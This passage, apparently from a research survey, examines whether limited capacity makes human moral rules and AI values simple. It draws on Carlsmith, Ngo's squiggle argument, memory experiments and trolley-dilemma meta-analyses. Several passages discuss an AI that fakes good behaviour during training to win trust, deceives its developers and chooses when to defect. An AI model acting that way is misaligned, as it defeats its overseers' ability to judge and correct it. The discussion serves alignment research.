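In one experiment, networks were trained to classify handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. The digit's color was an easy but unreliable clue. Networks trained on few examples relied on color, while those trained on more relied on shape. In another version, small watermarks predicted the answer better than shape did, but using them meant memorizing many separate patterns. Networks with a moderate amount of data used shape, and those with a lot of data switched to the watermarks. Across all the variations, the amount of data at which the theory predicted a switch correlated at 0.976 with the amount at which the networks actually switched. However, the networks changed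 gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden jump.

A child is like the learner with 200 cases, while a language model is more like the learner with 10,000 or far more. Earlier training may widen the difference. Marty and colleagues suggest that a network that has already learned from broad data needs fewer bits to describe a complex solution. If existing concepts shortened the description of Code B to 400 bits, and Code A still took 100, Code B would become the better choice at about 700 cases.

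Learning more detail doesn't always improve a network. The watermarks were reliable cues only in the settings where the network had trained, so a network that relied on them could fail elsewhere. Similarly, a language model trained on enough graded answers might learn the quirks of particular graders, if those quirks predicted the scores better than any moral principle did.

Plentiful data also favors the detailed code only if its details improve the predictions. If Code A made no more mistakes than Code B, Code A would remain shorter however many cases the learner saw. The two codes might still disagree about cases outside the data. For example, further training on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make a model misbehave much more widely, although *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found this effect highly sensitive to details such as response length.

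### What a complicated goal costs

A system can contain a code that predicts people's moral verdicts without having what people approve of as a goal. Carlsmith's report estimates how much a network with a trillion parameters would save by having the simplest possible goal instead of a complicated one that involves, say, honesty.

1. Suppose that at most 1% of the parameters, or 10 billion, store concepts as complex as honesty.
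2. Suppose that the network has at least 10,000 such concepts. (A large dictionary has about 500,000 words.)
3. Then each concept takes at most about a million parameters.
4. A goal that took only one parameter would save at most 999,999 of them, or about a millionth of the network.

The million is really an average, so honesty could take more than that, but Carlsmith considers the estimate quite conservative.

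Even a millionth overstates the saving, because the network needs the concept of honesty whatever its goal is. A network whose goal was to deceive its developers would still have to understand what they meant by honesty. The comparison should therefore count only what the network must add to turn a concept it already has into a goal. Carlsmith borrows the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger's picture of a goal as a pointer, a short label that picks out one of the stored concepts as the thing to pursue.

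Suppose the network has 2⁵⁰ concepts, or about 10¹⁵. Labels of 50 bits are long enough to give every concept its own, so the average label needn't be longer. If each bit takes one parameter, pointing at a concept with an average label takes at most about 50 more parameters than pointing at the concept with the shortest label. That is one twenty-billionth of the network's parameters, and the fraction would be smaller if a parameter could store several bits.

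A mind may not need a longer label to refer to a complicated concept than to a simple one. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. *Wabi-sabi* may be harder to learn, but once a mind has both concepts, it isn't obvious that pursuing it takes more parameters than pursuing pleasure.

If these figures are even roughly right, a shortage of parameters puts almost no pressure on a network to simplify its goals. Freeing fifty parameters out of a trillion would hardly improve its performance at anything else. This undermines the conclusion of the four-step argument, since values are among the parts of a network where simplification would save the least space.

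The estimate assumes that a network keeps something like a list of concepts, labels them efficiently, and has a separate slot for its goal. Carlsmith doubts that anyone should rely much on this picture. A real network's motives might be spread across many habits and reactions, with no single label to shorten. A system with a simple goal that only pretended to share its developers' aims would also have to work out when to cooperate and when to defect, and that reasoning might take more parameters than the simple goal saved.

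An experiment on mathematics gives the low estimate some indirect support. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised a language model's score on a set of math word problems from 76% to 91% by training just 13 numbers. These numbers shifted the model's roughly 7.6 billion parameters in directions the researchers had fixed beforehand. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. Training the same 13 numbers on example solutions raised the score only to 83%. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers to get most of the possible improvement. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have had the necessary knowledge and only needed to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. They didn't study goals, but their result makes it more plausible that a tiny change can redirect a large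 network once it has the relevant abilities.

The estimate is less reassuring about the bias that Mingard and colleagues measured, which doesn't depend on how much of the network a function takes up. If each extra bit in a goal's label made the goal half as likely before training, a goal with a label 50 bits longer would be about 10¹⁵ times less likely, however large the network was. But there would also be about 10¹⁵ times as many goals with labels that long, so the network could still easily end up with some complicated goal. Evidence from training could also overcome the difference, since 50 well-chosen yes-or-no answers provide 50 bits of information. The bias would matter most if simple and complicated goals led to the same behavior throughout training, because then the data could not favor either. This reasoning is a guess, because it extends a result about functions of seven inputs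 to the goals of an enormous network.

Carlsmith gives another reason to doubt that simplicity bias extends to goals. The bias may help networks learn because patterns in the real world are often simple. But unless there are moral facts for goals to match, a simple goal is no more accurate than a complicated one. A bias toward simple goals would then have to be something like a carryover from learning about the world, much as a person who didn't believe in moral facts might still prefer a simple morality because simple theories tend to be right about other things.

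Suppose training selected strongly for simple goals, and the simplest long-term goal happened to be maximizing the amount of hydrogen. A system trained only to collect gold coins should then end up with that goal, even if hydrogen had played no part in its training. Carlsmith is skeptical of such predictions, because gold would be much more prominent in that system's training, which might also make it easier for the system to adopt as a goal.

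### Ngo's argument from intelligence

In 2024 Ngo gave another argument for why AI systems might develop simple values, based on greater intelligence instead of limited capacity. He presented it as his own version of Yudkowsky's reasoning and did not claim to endorse it. The conclusion is that very capable systems might try to fill the universe with "squiggles", meaning copies of some tiny pattern that has no value to people.

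Ngo starts from the idea that intelligence involves compression. An intelligent agent finds a higher-level pattern, such as a cat in an image or a scientific law in observations of the planets, and stores it with whatever details don't fit, rather than storing every pixel or observation. As agents become more intelligent, they should represent things more compactly, and Ngo assumes that this applies to their goals as well as their beliefs.

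He then asks which goals are simplest to represent. He expects them to have two features, both of which maximizing squiggles has. First, an agent can evaluate them piece by piece and add up the results. It can count squiggles in each tiny region of space separately, whereas no tiny region contains a measurable amount of freedom or justice. Second, they apply very broadly. "More squiggles in this room" requires a definition of a room that covers awkward borderline cases, while physics much more cleanly defines the whole region of the universe that the agent could ever affect.

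Making squiggles during training would earn a system a low score, but Ngo argues that a system that knew it was being trained might behave well so that people would trust it later. Nearly any far-reaching goal would give it a reason to do this, and its behavior would therefore depend very little on which goal it had. Pressure toward simple representations could then keep simplifying the goal without visibly changing how the system acted. Because training data can't distinguish between goals in this situation, even a weak bias might decide which goal the system ends up with.

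Ngo again uses utilitarianism, his main example of value systematization, as the human comparison, but here he orders its varieties by simplicity. Some utilitarians think welfare consists of a list of goods. Others define it as the satisfaction of preferences, which removes the list but gives weight to preferences that seem pointless. Hedonistic utilitarians count only pleasure, and the most extreme of them would fill the universe with whatever arrangement of matter produces the most of it, which looks a lot like making squiggles to anyone who doesn't share their view.

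Several readers objected that good compression keeps the information it compresses. They argued that an agent that finds a more compact way to describe the world should translate its old goal into the new terms rather than replace it with a shorter one. One reader added that a mind with enough storage gains nothing from simplifying a representation if that makes it less useful. Ngo answered that goals and beliefs may not be cleanly separate. He said that, for a person, having a goal often feels much like being convinced that something is good, and that his own mind tries to simplify his moral goals much as it simplifies his beliefs.

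That may describe some people fairly, but it doesn't explain why an agent would accept the loss. A belief that leaves out important details leads to mistakes, so an agent has a reason to restore them. A simplified goal that leaves out honesty is also a mistake by the standard of the original goal. The agent would fail to notice this only if the simplification had already changed the standard it used to check.

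Another objection was that more capable minds represent more things, as well as representing each thing more compactly. A mouse has no representation of calculus, so a person's knowledge of calculus isn't a compressed version of the mouse's. Goals seem to follow the same pattern. A dog's goals are more complicated than a single-celled organism's, and a person's are more complicated than a dog's. The mathematician Terence Tao wants to prove theorems that most people couldn't understand. Another reader considered a possible defense of Ngo, that richer concepts also make very simple new goals available. But they should make complicated new goals available just as easily, so they don't favor either kind.

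Readers also questioned the word "compressed". A network may summarize a picture of a dog with a few active internal features, but computing those features from the pixels can require a very complicated function. Ngo replied that the concept of a dog should include the features it draws on, such as fur and a nose, since otherwise any concept with its own single unit in the network would count as equally simple. His definition is reasonable, but under it a short summary no longer shows that the goal behind it is simple. It also differs from the pointer picture, in which the network has already learned to represent fur and noses and the goal adds only a label.

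Several readers doubted the comparison with utilitarians. Most philosophers are not hedonistic utilitarians, and those who are may still care about their families and enjoy complex music. One reader said that becoming wiser had always made them appreciate more how intricate their values were. Ngo agreed that few people are completely committed to hedonistic utilitarianism, but still found it striking that some care about it at all.

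Yudkowsky joined the discussion and treated the simplicity of squiggles as much less important than Ngo had. He said that the goals could just as well involve giant mechanical clocks, because his concern is that an AI system would pursue something worthless even from a very broad-minded point of view. He guesses that the objects would be small mainly because an agent that scores a point for each object will make them as small as it can. When asked how likely a superintelligent system beyond human control would be to value tiny squiggles above all, he estimated the chance at about one in four and said that he had never considered the question before.

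He also wrote that he wouldn't be shocked if AI goals ended up "far more complicated than human ones". Gradient descent might create internal preferences much faster than natural selection and human learning do, and the system might keep many of them after reflecting on its values. He thought the preferences were much less likely to survive reflection than to form. Alternatively, the system's earliest way of reflecting on its values might pick up a lot of arbitrary detail that then becomes permanent.

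## Measurements of memory and capacity in people and networks

The theories of moral heuristics and of simple AI values both assume limited capacity, but researchers measure capacity differently in people and in networks. In people, they usually measure how many items someone can keep in mind, or how quickly someone can take in information and act on it. In networks, they usually measure how many bits the parameters can store.

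### Limits on human memory and speed

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested that people can remember about seven chunks over a short time. A chunk is a group of items remembered as one unit, such as a familiar phrase. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), Nelson Cowan describes Miller's number as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device. Cowan reviewed many kinds of experiment and concluded that the real limit is three to five chunks, averaging about four. Psychologists still debate how to define and measure this limit. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, many think attention can keep only a certain number of chunks active, while others attribute the limit to several separate stores.

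A doctor trying to remember thirty facts about ten patients is far over Cowan's limit of four chunks, although experience helps. Someone who has seen many cases of meningitis can remember a fever, a headache and a stiff neck as a single chunk, so the number of bits in four chunks varies.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behavior uses about 10 bits of information per second. A fast typist copying a manuscript types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, and each character carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. Players who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded first study it for around 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so they take in roughly 12 bits a second. The estimate of 10 is rough, since the rates Zheng and Meister collected range from about 5 bits a second for memorizing binary digits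 to between 30 and 50 for recognizing objects. The senses gather around a billion bits a second, and people act on about one hundred-millionth of that.

This is partly because people follow only one line of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. A doctor comparing ten patients has to do much the same while more patients arrive.

Storage seems to be much less scarce. Zheng and Meister put the number of synapses, the connections between brain cells, at about 10¹⁴. They allow 5 bits for the strength of each synapse, enough to distinguish 32 strengths, a figure from Bartol and colleagues. This gives an upper bound of 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 50 terabytes. They think the true capacity is far lower, because many combinations of strengths would not make a working brain.

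They then estimate how much information could ever enter the brain. The human genome contains at most 6 billion bits. A person who absorbed 10 bits a second for 100 years, without sleeping, would acquire about 30 billion more. Together these come to about 5 gigabytes, roughly a ten-thousandth of what the synapses could represent. If this is right, people keep their moral rules short because they have little time to learn them and little attention with which to apply them, not because they are running out of storage.

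This estimate assumes that experiences people never attend to have little lasting effect on the brain. Zheng and Meister defend the assumption with an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes and their visual brain areas partly rewired. Learning the new range of angles perfectly would have required only about 2 bits. One example can't rule out larger effects elsewhere, but even if people took in a thousand times more information than Zheng and Meister think, the upper bound on synaptic storage would still exceed that amount.

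### Bits per parameter

To measure how much a network has memorized, researchers have to separate what it memorized from what it can work out. A model that can add, for example, can give a sum correctly without having memorized it. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) therefore trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 equally likely possibilities. Each token carried 11 bits, so each string contained 704 bits.

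The researchers treated memorization as a kind of compression. If someone with access to the trained model could write down a 704-bit string in only 200 bits, the model had memorized the other 504. For *N* strings, the total is

*704 × N − bits still needed to write down the strings with the model's help*

Models memorized small sets of strings completely. As the sets grew, the total amount memorized stopped rising at a level roughly proportional to the number of parameters. A model with 6.86 million parameters, for example, could hold about 25 million bits. Across models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, the average was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training might not have found the best way to store the strings, so the true capacity could be higher. Using 32 bits instead of 16 to represent each parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, which suggests that most of the extra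 bits were not used to store the strings.

Morris and colleagues then trained models on ordinary text, where general patterns help with prediction. The models memorized particular passages until they reached capacity. With more text than that, they memorized less about each passage and became better at predicting new text. Around the point where the information in the text matched the model's capacity, predictions on new text got worse before they improved, an effect known as double descent. One explanation they offer is that a model without room for every passage has to share information between passages, and so learns patterns that apply to many.

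Their result is the best evidence that a shortage of storage can push a network from particular cases toward general rules. Large models are short of storage too. At the measured rate, a model with 8 billion parameters would hold about 3.6 gigabytes, and Morris and colleagues mention one of that size trained on about 7 terabytes of text, nearly 2,000 times as much. But general rules can be complicated. Finnish grammar, for example, applies to every Finnish sentence and still fills a thick book. Networks can also favor simple functions without being short of storage, as Mingard and colleagues showed with a network that could represent every function available to it.

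### Are brains more constrained than networks?

A rough calculation puts a human childhood and a network's storage on the same scale. Suppose a person takes in 10 bits a second for 16 hours a day until the age of 18:

*10 bits × 57,600 seconds × 6,570 days ≈ 3.8 billion bits*

A model with a billion parameters would store about 3.6 billion bits at the rate that Morris and colleagues measured.

The two numbers are close, but they measure different things. The human figure is the amount that passes through a person, who forgets most of it. The network figure is the most a model can retain, measured with meaningless strings repeated many times in training. The human figure also leaves out what comes from the genome, and it depends heavily on the chosen rate. At 39 bits a second, which Zheng and Meister list for speech, it would be about 15 billion.

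The network figure extrapolates from models at most a fiftieth of that size. Morris and colleagues used their capacity estimate to predict how well an observer could tell whether a given passage was in the training data of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing, they predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 for three amounts of training text, and the actual scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96. This makes the extrapolation more plausible, but it doesn't mean that a teenager and a billion-parameter model hold the same amount of knowledge or need equally simple rules.

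The same measurements are relevant to Ngo's claim in *Value systematization* that human brains are "much more size- and data-constrained than artificial neural networks". He infers that early human-level AI systems probably won't need to favor simplicity as much as people do.

He seems to be right about data. At 160 words a minute, which Zheng and Meister cite as a comfortable pace for listeners, a child who heard speech during every waking minute until 18 would hear about a billion words. The 8-billion-parameter model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 15,000 times as many. A child also sees and touches things, and at a billion bits a second, the senses would gather several thousand times more raw data over 18 years than that model's training text contains. But very little of this is about right and wrong. The amount of raw data probably matters less for learning moral rules than the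 number of conversations and incidents, and a language model has been trained on far more descriptions of those.

The remark about size is harder to defend. A brain has over 10,000 synapses for each parameter in the 8-billion-parameter model. Even a trillion-parameter model would store only about 1/140 of the upper bound for the brain. That comparison somewhat overstates the brain's advantage, because 5 bits is the range of strengths a synapse can take, while 3.6 bits is what a parameter has been shown to store, out of the 16 used to represent it. If Zheng and Meister are right about how little information the brain takes in, it may contain no more than a network of about ten billion parameters could store, even though it has room for far more.

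Ngo may have meant, correctly, that engineers can enlarge a network while nobody can enlarge a human brain. His conclusion can also hold without the point about size, since a learner with more examples has better reason to adopt detailed rules. But the idea that people and networks simplify because they run out of the same resource is wrong. People have spare memory capacity and little to fill it with, while a large language model is trained on far more text than it can memorize.

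### Similar failures on memory tasks

People and language models resemble each other much more closely in tests of working memory. In the N-back task, a person sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter *N* places earlier. People get worse as *N* rises. They also tend to mistake lures for matches. A lure is a letter that matches one near the right place, such as three back when the task asks about two back.

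Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, gave this task to 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt included three solved examples, and the models saw the correct answers for earlier letters. Gong measured sensitivity, or *d′*, which compares a model's responses to matches and non-matches and equals zero if the model is guessing.

| Letters back | Median *d′* of all 15 models | *d′* of the largest model |
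|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.57 | 4.28 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 1.29 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 1.15 |

In the two-back task, the models wrongly reported a match for a median of 79% of lures right next to the correct position, but only 4% of other non-matches.

Such errors are surprising because a language model doesn't have to store the letters in memory. The whole series stays in its input, and the model can retrieve letters through attention, which gives each earlier position a weight and then uses those weights to average what the positions contain. The errors might occur because the weights fall on a neighbor of the right letter, or because traces of other letters interfere with the answer even when the weights fall on the right one.

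Gong's evidence favors interference. When models missed a true match, the parts of the network that mattered most for the task had attended to the wrong place in only 16% of cases at two back, 7% at three back and 8% at four back. So the models usually found the right letter but misread it. In errors on lures, which are matching letters in the wrong position, attention mostly did go to the lure. But for 95% of these errors at two back, a simple classifier could detect from the models' internal activity that the letter was in the wrong position, so the models contained information about the position but made little use of it in their answers.

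Gong confirmed this by altering the models. Sharpening their attention raised *d′* by a median of only 0.05, while removing half of the information about the identity of every letter except the correct one raised it by 0.60. In the largest model, *d′* on the three-back task rose from 1.60 to 3.38.

People make a similar kind of mistake. *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (Oberauer, 2019) reports experiments in which participants memorized lists of words and then had to recall one of them. With longer lists, they remembered the words but lost track of which went where, so they more often gave a different word from the same list but very rarely one that wasn't on it.

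Models also have trouble reporting a current value after reading outdated ones. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, give the example of a patient whose blood pressure is 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge. In their test, a model read a long stream of such updates for up to 46 categories and had to report the latest value of each. Accuracy fell toward zero, roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, and the models often answered with earlier values. Input length didn't explain the errors, because with length held constant, one model was almost always right when tracking two categories but right less than 5% of the time when tracking 46.

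In people, accuracy on tasks like this levels off after a certain amount of outdated information. Wang and Sun cite research that attributes the leveling off to an ability to discard old associations. Telling the models to forget earlier updates hardly helped. Adding a fake exchange in which the model seemed to have already answered the question about those updates helped much more, apparently because the model then treated what followed as a new task.

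Both people and models show interference in memory, but *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) found that its direction differs. In people, new information usually disrupts memory for old information more than the reverse. Chattaraj and Raj asked 39 models for either the first or the latest value of each category, and every model did worse on the latest. After 300 values per category, average accuracy was about 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest.

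### Newer models and written reasoning

Gong tested no current frontier models, and the models tested had to answer immediately. A model that can write notes might avoid the problem, as a doctor does by using a chart. The evidence on this varies by task.

Written reasoning has helped models handle outdated information less than one might expect. In tests that ended in May 2025, Wang and Sun compared four models with versions that reason before answering, and only one of the reasoning versions did better. Chattaraj and Raj found that reasoning models were better than others at recalling the first value but not the latest. OpenAI's o1 ranked first of 39 models on first values but 35th on latest values. GPT-5 also did much worse on latest values than on first values. But Claude 4.5 Opus scored about 170 out of 188 on latest values, nearly as well as on first values, so some recent models largely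 don't have this weakness.

Wang and Sun found that larger models handled outdated information better, while Chattaraj and Raj found no significant relationship between size and performance. Chattaraj and Raj suspect the results differ because they included more models that use only some of their parameters for each token.

Better design can reduce the interference. *Learning to Forget* (2026) describes a memory system with a trained gate for discarding old entries. It was right 97% of the time after ten outdated updates, while the best alternative was right 18% of the time after two. Gong trained small transformers specifically on the N-back task, and those with two layers and a suitable way of representing position did equally well however far back they had to look. Having finitely many parameters therefore does not make the working-memory limits of current models inevitable. The two can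 still be connected, since *Compress and Forget* (2026) reports that storing a model's parameters with fewer bits makes interference from old information worse.

In the broadest test of recent models, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical items in a row, such as repeated letter "a"s separated by commas. Models counted exactly up to some length, with a median of 50 items, and then abruptly failed. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89, Claude Fable 5 reached 317, and the best model reached 627. A person with a pencil could continue indefinitely. When models were allowed to reason, they used a median of 224 times as many tokens, but the median count did not change.

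In the same study, Dai and Fan give a reason why notes help with some tasks and not others. In a second task, models had to keep track of four objects as they swapped places. Reasoning improved 12 of the 13 models tested with and without it, and the median improvement was 4.6-fold. A model can write "the key is now in the box" and find its place in the story again. A note such as "37 so far" is less useful in a row of identical letters, because nothing marks where the 37th one was. Dai and Fan also turned off tools, so a model that could run a short program might count much further.

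Most moral problems look more like the objects than the letters. Patients have names and symptoms, and a model can write down what it knows about each. Three facts about each of ten patients would fit in a small table that the model could reread while deciding. A model that uses notes well has less reason than a doctor to rely on the queue, although it could still act on an old blood pressure reading.

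### Whether these limits could shape values

Limits that affect which rules an agent can store are more likely to shape its values than limits on applying those rules.

| Resource | People | Language models | Mainly affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items kept in mind | About 4 chunks | No direct equivalent; N-back performance falls as *N* rises | Thinking in the moment |
| Speed | About 10 bits per second | No fixed limit; more computation costs more money | Thinking in the moment |
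| Resistance to outdated information | Accuracy levels off | Accuracy keeps falling in most models | Thinking in the moment |
| Storage | At most about 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, probably mostly unused | About 3.6 bits per parameter | Stored rules |
| Words available for learning | At most about 1 billion by age 18 | 15 trillion tokens for one 8-billion-parameter model | Stored rules |

Moral rules need very little storage, although storage is the obvious candidate for the limit in networks. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the fifty-rule code from the description-length example would take up about 560 parameters. Memorizing a million yes-or-no verdicts would take about 280,000, a tiny fraction of the parameters in an 8-billion-parameter network, plus whatever the network needed to recognize the cases. Moral concepts take much more room, but a network needs those whatever its goal is, as Carlsmith points out.

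Limits on thinking in the moment mostly affect behavior. A model that confuses a patient's current blood pressure with an earlier reading may treat the wrong person first, even if its only value is patients' health. Such limits could also affect what a model learns, because training changes its parameters based on how well it performs with the abilities it has at the time.

Suppose developers train a model to run a busy clinic and reward it for good results. Each patient's condition changes many times, but their arrival time does not. A model that often mixes up old and new readings would sometimes do worse by comparing patients' conditions than by following the queue. Gradient descent would then strengthen the habit of following the queue, and that habit might remain after the model became better at tracking the readings.

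Ngo suggests another way that limits on thinking could affect stored values. If developers reward a system for accurately describing its intentions before it acts, the system may come to favor intentions that are quick to describe and justify. Further training could then build this preference into its parameters. This pressure toward simplicity would come from the effort of explaining a value, so it would exist even if the network had unlimited storage.

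Both ideas are conjectures, since none of these memory studies measured what a model values. An experiment could test the first by training a model on clinic cases full of outdated readings and then giving it clean records. If the model began comparing patients, the queue had only been a workaround for the outdated readings. If it kept to the queue, the limit would have produced a lasting rule, and researchers would still need to determine whether the model valued that rule for its own sake or followed it out of habit.

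## Experiments that restrict people's thinking during moral judgment

The four-step argument claims that people's moral rules are simple because their cognition is limited. If so, people should rely on rules more when their thinking is further restricted. Psychologists have tested this for nearly two decades by giving volunteers moral problems while rushing them, tiring them or keeping their memory busy.

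Most of these experiments use sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several others. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and the volunteer can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push somebody off a bridge into the trolley's path. Acting kills one person and saves five in both cases, but people tend to approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing.

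### The dual-process model

The psychologist Joshua Greene explains this difference with a dual-process model of moral judgment. In the model, quick, automatic emotional responses usually lead people to refuse to kill one person to save several. This is called the deontological answer because it fits ideas of duties and rights. Slower, effortful reasoning about costs and benefits usually leads people to approve of the killing, which is the utilitarian answer. The thought of pushing a man off a bridge provokes a strong emotional response that reasoning rarely overrides, while the thought of hitting a switch provokes little or none.

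The early evidence came largely from brain scans, which show what activity accompanies a judgment but not what causes the judgment, as Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* explains. Interfering with people's reasoning is a better test of cause. If the model is right, people whose reasoning is hampered should give fewer utilitarian answers or take longer to reach them.

Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2008), in *Cognitive load selectively interferes with utilitarian moral judgment*, ran this test on 82 participants. Each dilemma appeared on a screen one character at a time, with a stream of digits scrolling beneath it. Some of the time, participants had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. This task slowed utilitarian answers by about three-quarters of a second, but did not significantly affect the speed of deontological answers or how often participants gave either kind.

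The delay fits Greene's model, since it suggests that utilitarian answers depend more on the kind of attention that the digit task used up. It is much weaker evidence that limited thinking makes people follow rules, because participants seem to have spent a little longer on the harder reasoning and reached the same verdicts.

Some later experiments did find changes in the verdicts. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) describes one by Trémolière and Bonnefon, in which participants had to remember a pattern of dots while they judged. When killing one person would save five, participants with a complicated pattern approved less often than those with an easy one. When it would save 500, the difficulty of the pattern made no difference. That looks like resource rationality, since more lives justify more effort. However, other researchers pointed out that participants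 with the easy pattern approved about as often for five lives as for 500. Only participants with the complicated pattern responded to the number of lives saved, which is odd if burdening people stops them from weighing harms against benefits.

### Two meta-analyses

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, screened 7,869 records and ended up with 68 studies of 14,003 people. The studies had altered people's thinking in four ways:

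- giving them a second task, such as remembering a string of characters
- tiring or stressing them beforehand, for example by keeping them awake
- prompting them to think carefully or to go with their gut
- setting a deadline or making them wait before answering

Rehren included only judgments about what someone should do or what is acceptable, and left out studies that asked participants what they themselves would do.

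The pooled effect was *g* = 0.06 (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12), where *g* is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. A positive value means that more thinking went with more utilitarian judgments. The effect's size matters more than its narrow miss of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). If the answers follow a bell curve, a random person from the group that was freer to think would give a more utilitarian judgment than a random person from the other group about 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

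Even this small effect may be inflated. Very few small published studies had results against Greene's model, which suggests that such studies often went unpublished. Rehren tried two standard corrections for this bias. Trim-and-fill adds estimates for the studies that seem to be missing. PET-PEESE estimates what a very precise study would find, and it tends to overcorrect.

| Evidence in Rehren's analysis | Pooled effect (*g*) |
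|---|---|
| All studies | 0.06 |
| Peer-reviewed studies only | 0.08 |
| Studies without peer review | −0.05 |
| Only dilemmas involving direct bodily harm, like the footbridge | 0.03 |
| Studies that confirmed their manipulation had worked | 0.11 |
| After trim-and-fill | −0.02 |
| After PET-PEESE | −0.11 |

The result most favorable to Greene's model is an effect of 0.11 in studies with a manipulation check, such as confirming that rushed participants answered faster. This effect differs significantly from zero, but not from the results of the other studies. Dilemmas like the footbridge, which Greene considers the proper test, produced no significant effect. Studies that combined several ways of altering people's thinking should have produced the largest effect, but theirs was −0.09, opposite to the model's prediction.

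The results also varied widely. About 81% of the variation came from real differences between effects within the same study, and about 2% from differences between studies. The effect was larger among students and among Europeans (0.15 for each), and Rehren knows of no version of the model that predicts this.

A larger meta-analysis came to a more positive conclusion. *Intuitive deontology?* (Fahrenwaldt, Fiedler, Olsen and Rahal, 2025, *Psychological Bulletin*) pooled 731 effects from 139 studies and found a small but significant tendency for intuition to favor deontological answers, with an odds ratio of 1.18 (interval 1.10 to 1.26). If half of the people who reflect give the deontological answer, this ratio means that about 54% of people relying on intuition would give it (interval about 52% to 56%).

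The two analyses disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A standard formula puts the odds ratio on roughly the same scale as Rehren's result:

*ln(1.18) × √3 / π ≈ 0.09*

The converted interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.13, so it overlaps most of Rehren's. Rehren had 109 effects, and a larger collection can distinguish a smaller average from zero. Study selection may explain some of the remaining gap, since Rehren included only four kinds of manipulation and only judgments about what is right or acceptable. Publication bias is harder to assess. The 2025 search also covered gray literature (work outside the usual journals), but no search can find results that nobody wrote up. A narrow interval doesn't rule out this bias, because it reflects only the studies found.

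If the larger estimate is exactly right, then in the example above, 54 out of 100 people relying on intuition would refuse to sacrifice one person for several, as would 50 out of 100 people with a better chance to think. Restricting thought would account for four of the 54 refusals, and something else must explain the other 50.

### Intuitions on both sides

An average close to zero could hide larger effects that cancel out. This could happen if, as hybrid models of moral judgment hold, a dilemma can trigger a utilitarian and a deontological intuition at the same time. In these models, the stronger intuition usually determines a person's first answer, and people are more likely to change that answer on reflection if the two were about equally strong. In *Dual processes and moral conflict* (2017), Białek and De Neys presented early evidence that people who give deontological answers also feel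 the pull of the utilitarian answer without having to reason.

To test whether people need slow reasoning to overcome a rule and give a utilitarian answer, Bago and De Neys asked them to answer each dilemma twice, first with whatever came to mind and then after careful thought. Quinlan and Cohen report that both answers were utilitarian in about 74% of the pairs, both were deontological in 10%, and the answer changed from deontological to utilitarian in only about 11%. So when people ended with a utilitarian answer, they had usually given it from the start, without slow reasoning.

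According to a hybrid model, keeping people's memory busy can make their choices more or less utilitarian, depending on which intuition is stronger. Zheng, Wang and Tian (2025), in *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, gave 102 university students four dilemmas in two versions. In the action version, the student decided whether to divert the trolley. In the omission version, a friend was about to divert it, and the student decided whether to stop the friend. In the action version, students who had to remember a complicated pattern of dots made more utilitarian choices than students with an easy pattern, the opposite of what Greene's model predicts. In the omission version, the difficulty of the pattern made no difference.

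Zheng and colleagues had predicted this result. They argue that thinking about one's own responsibility for a death takes effort, so people with less attention to spare worry about it less. Still, hybrid models could fit almost any result unless researchers measure the strength of each intuition beforehand. The models do at least show that a utilitarian answer can be the one that takes less effort.

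### Reflection that strengthens rules

Thinking can also make people follow moral rules more closely. The standard trolley problem is a poor test of this, because the utilitarian answer is always to act and the deontological answer is always to do nothing. A person who refuses to push one man to his death to save five others may respect the rule against killing, care little about the five, or dislike getting involved.

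Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023), in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, separated these possibilities by writing four versions of each of 12 scenarios. A moral norm forbade the action in two versions and required it in the other two. Within each pair, acting did more good than harm in one version and more harm than good in the other. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much people's answers depended on norms, on consequences and on a general preference for inaction.

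The researchers told some participants to trust their gut and others to think of reasons that would justify their answers. In all three experiments, the group that thought of reasons had higher sensitivity to norms, measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Experiment | Participants | Trust your gut | Think of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, United States | 165 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Laboratory, students | 249 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
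| Online, United Kingdom | 503 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

Sensitivity to consequences rose in only one of the experiments. The third experiment also had a group that paused to think about their gut reactions. Their sensitivity to norms was 0.59, about the same as that of people who just trusted their gut. The three groups took similar amounts of time, so what people thought about seems to have mattered more than how long they thought.

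If people followed norms only to save effort, asking them for reasons should have weakened the norms' influence. However, participants who looked for reasons also expected to explain some of their answers later. A norm such as "don't kill" is easy to defend to a stranger, so some participants may have chosen answers that would sound respectable.

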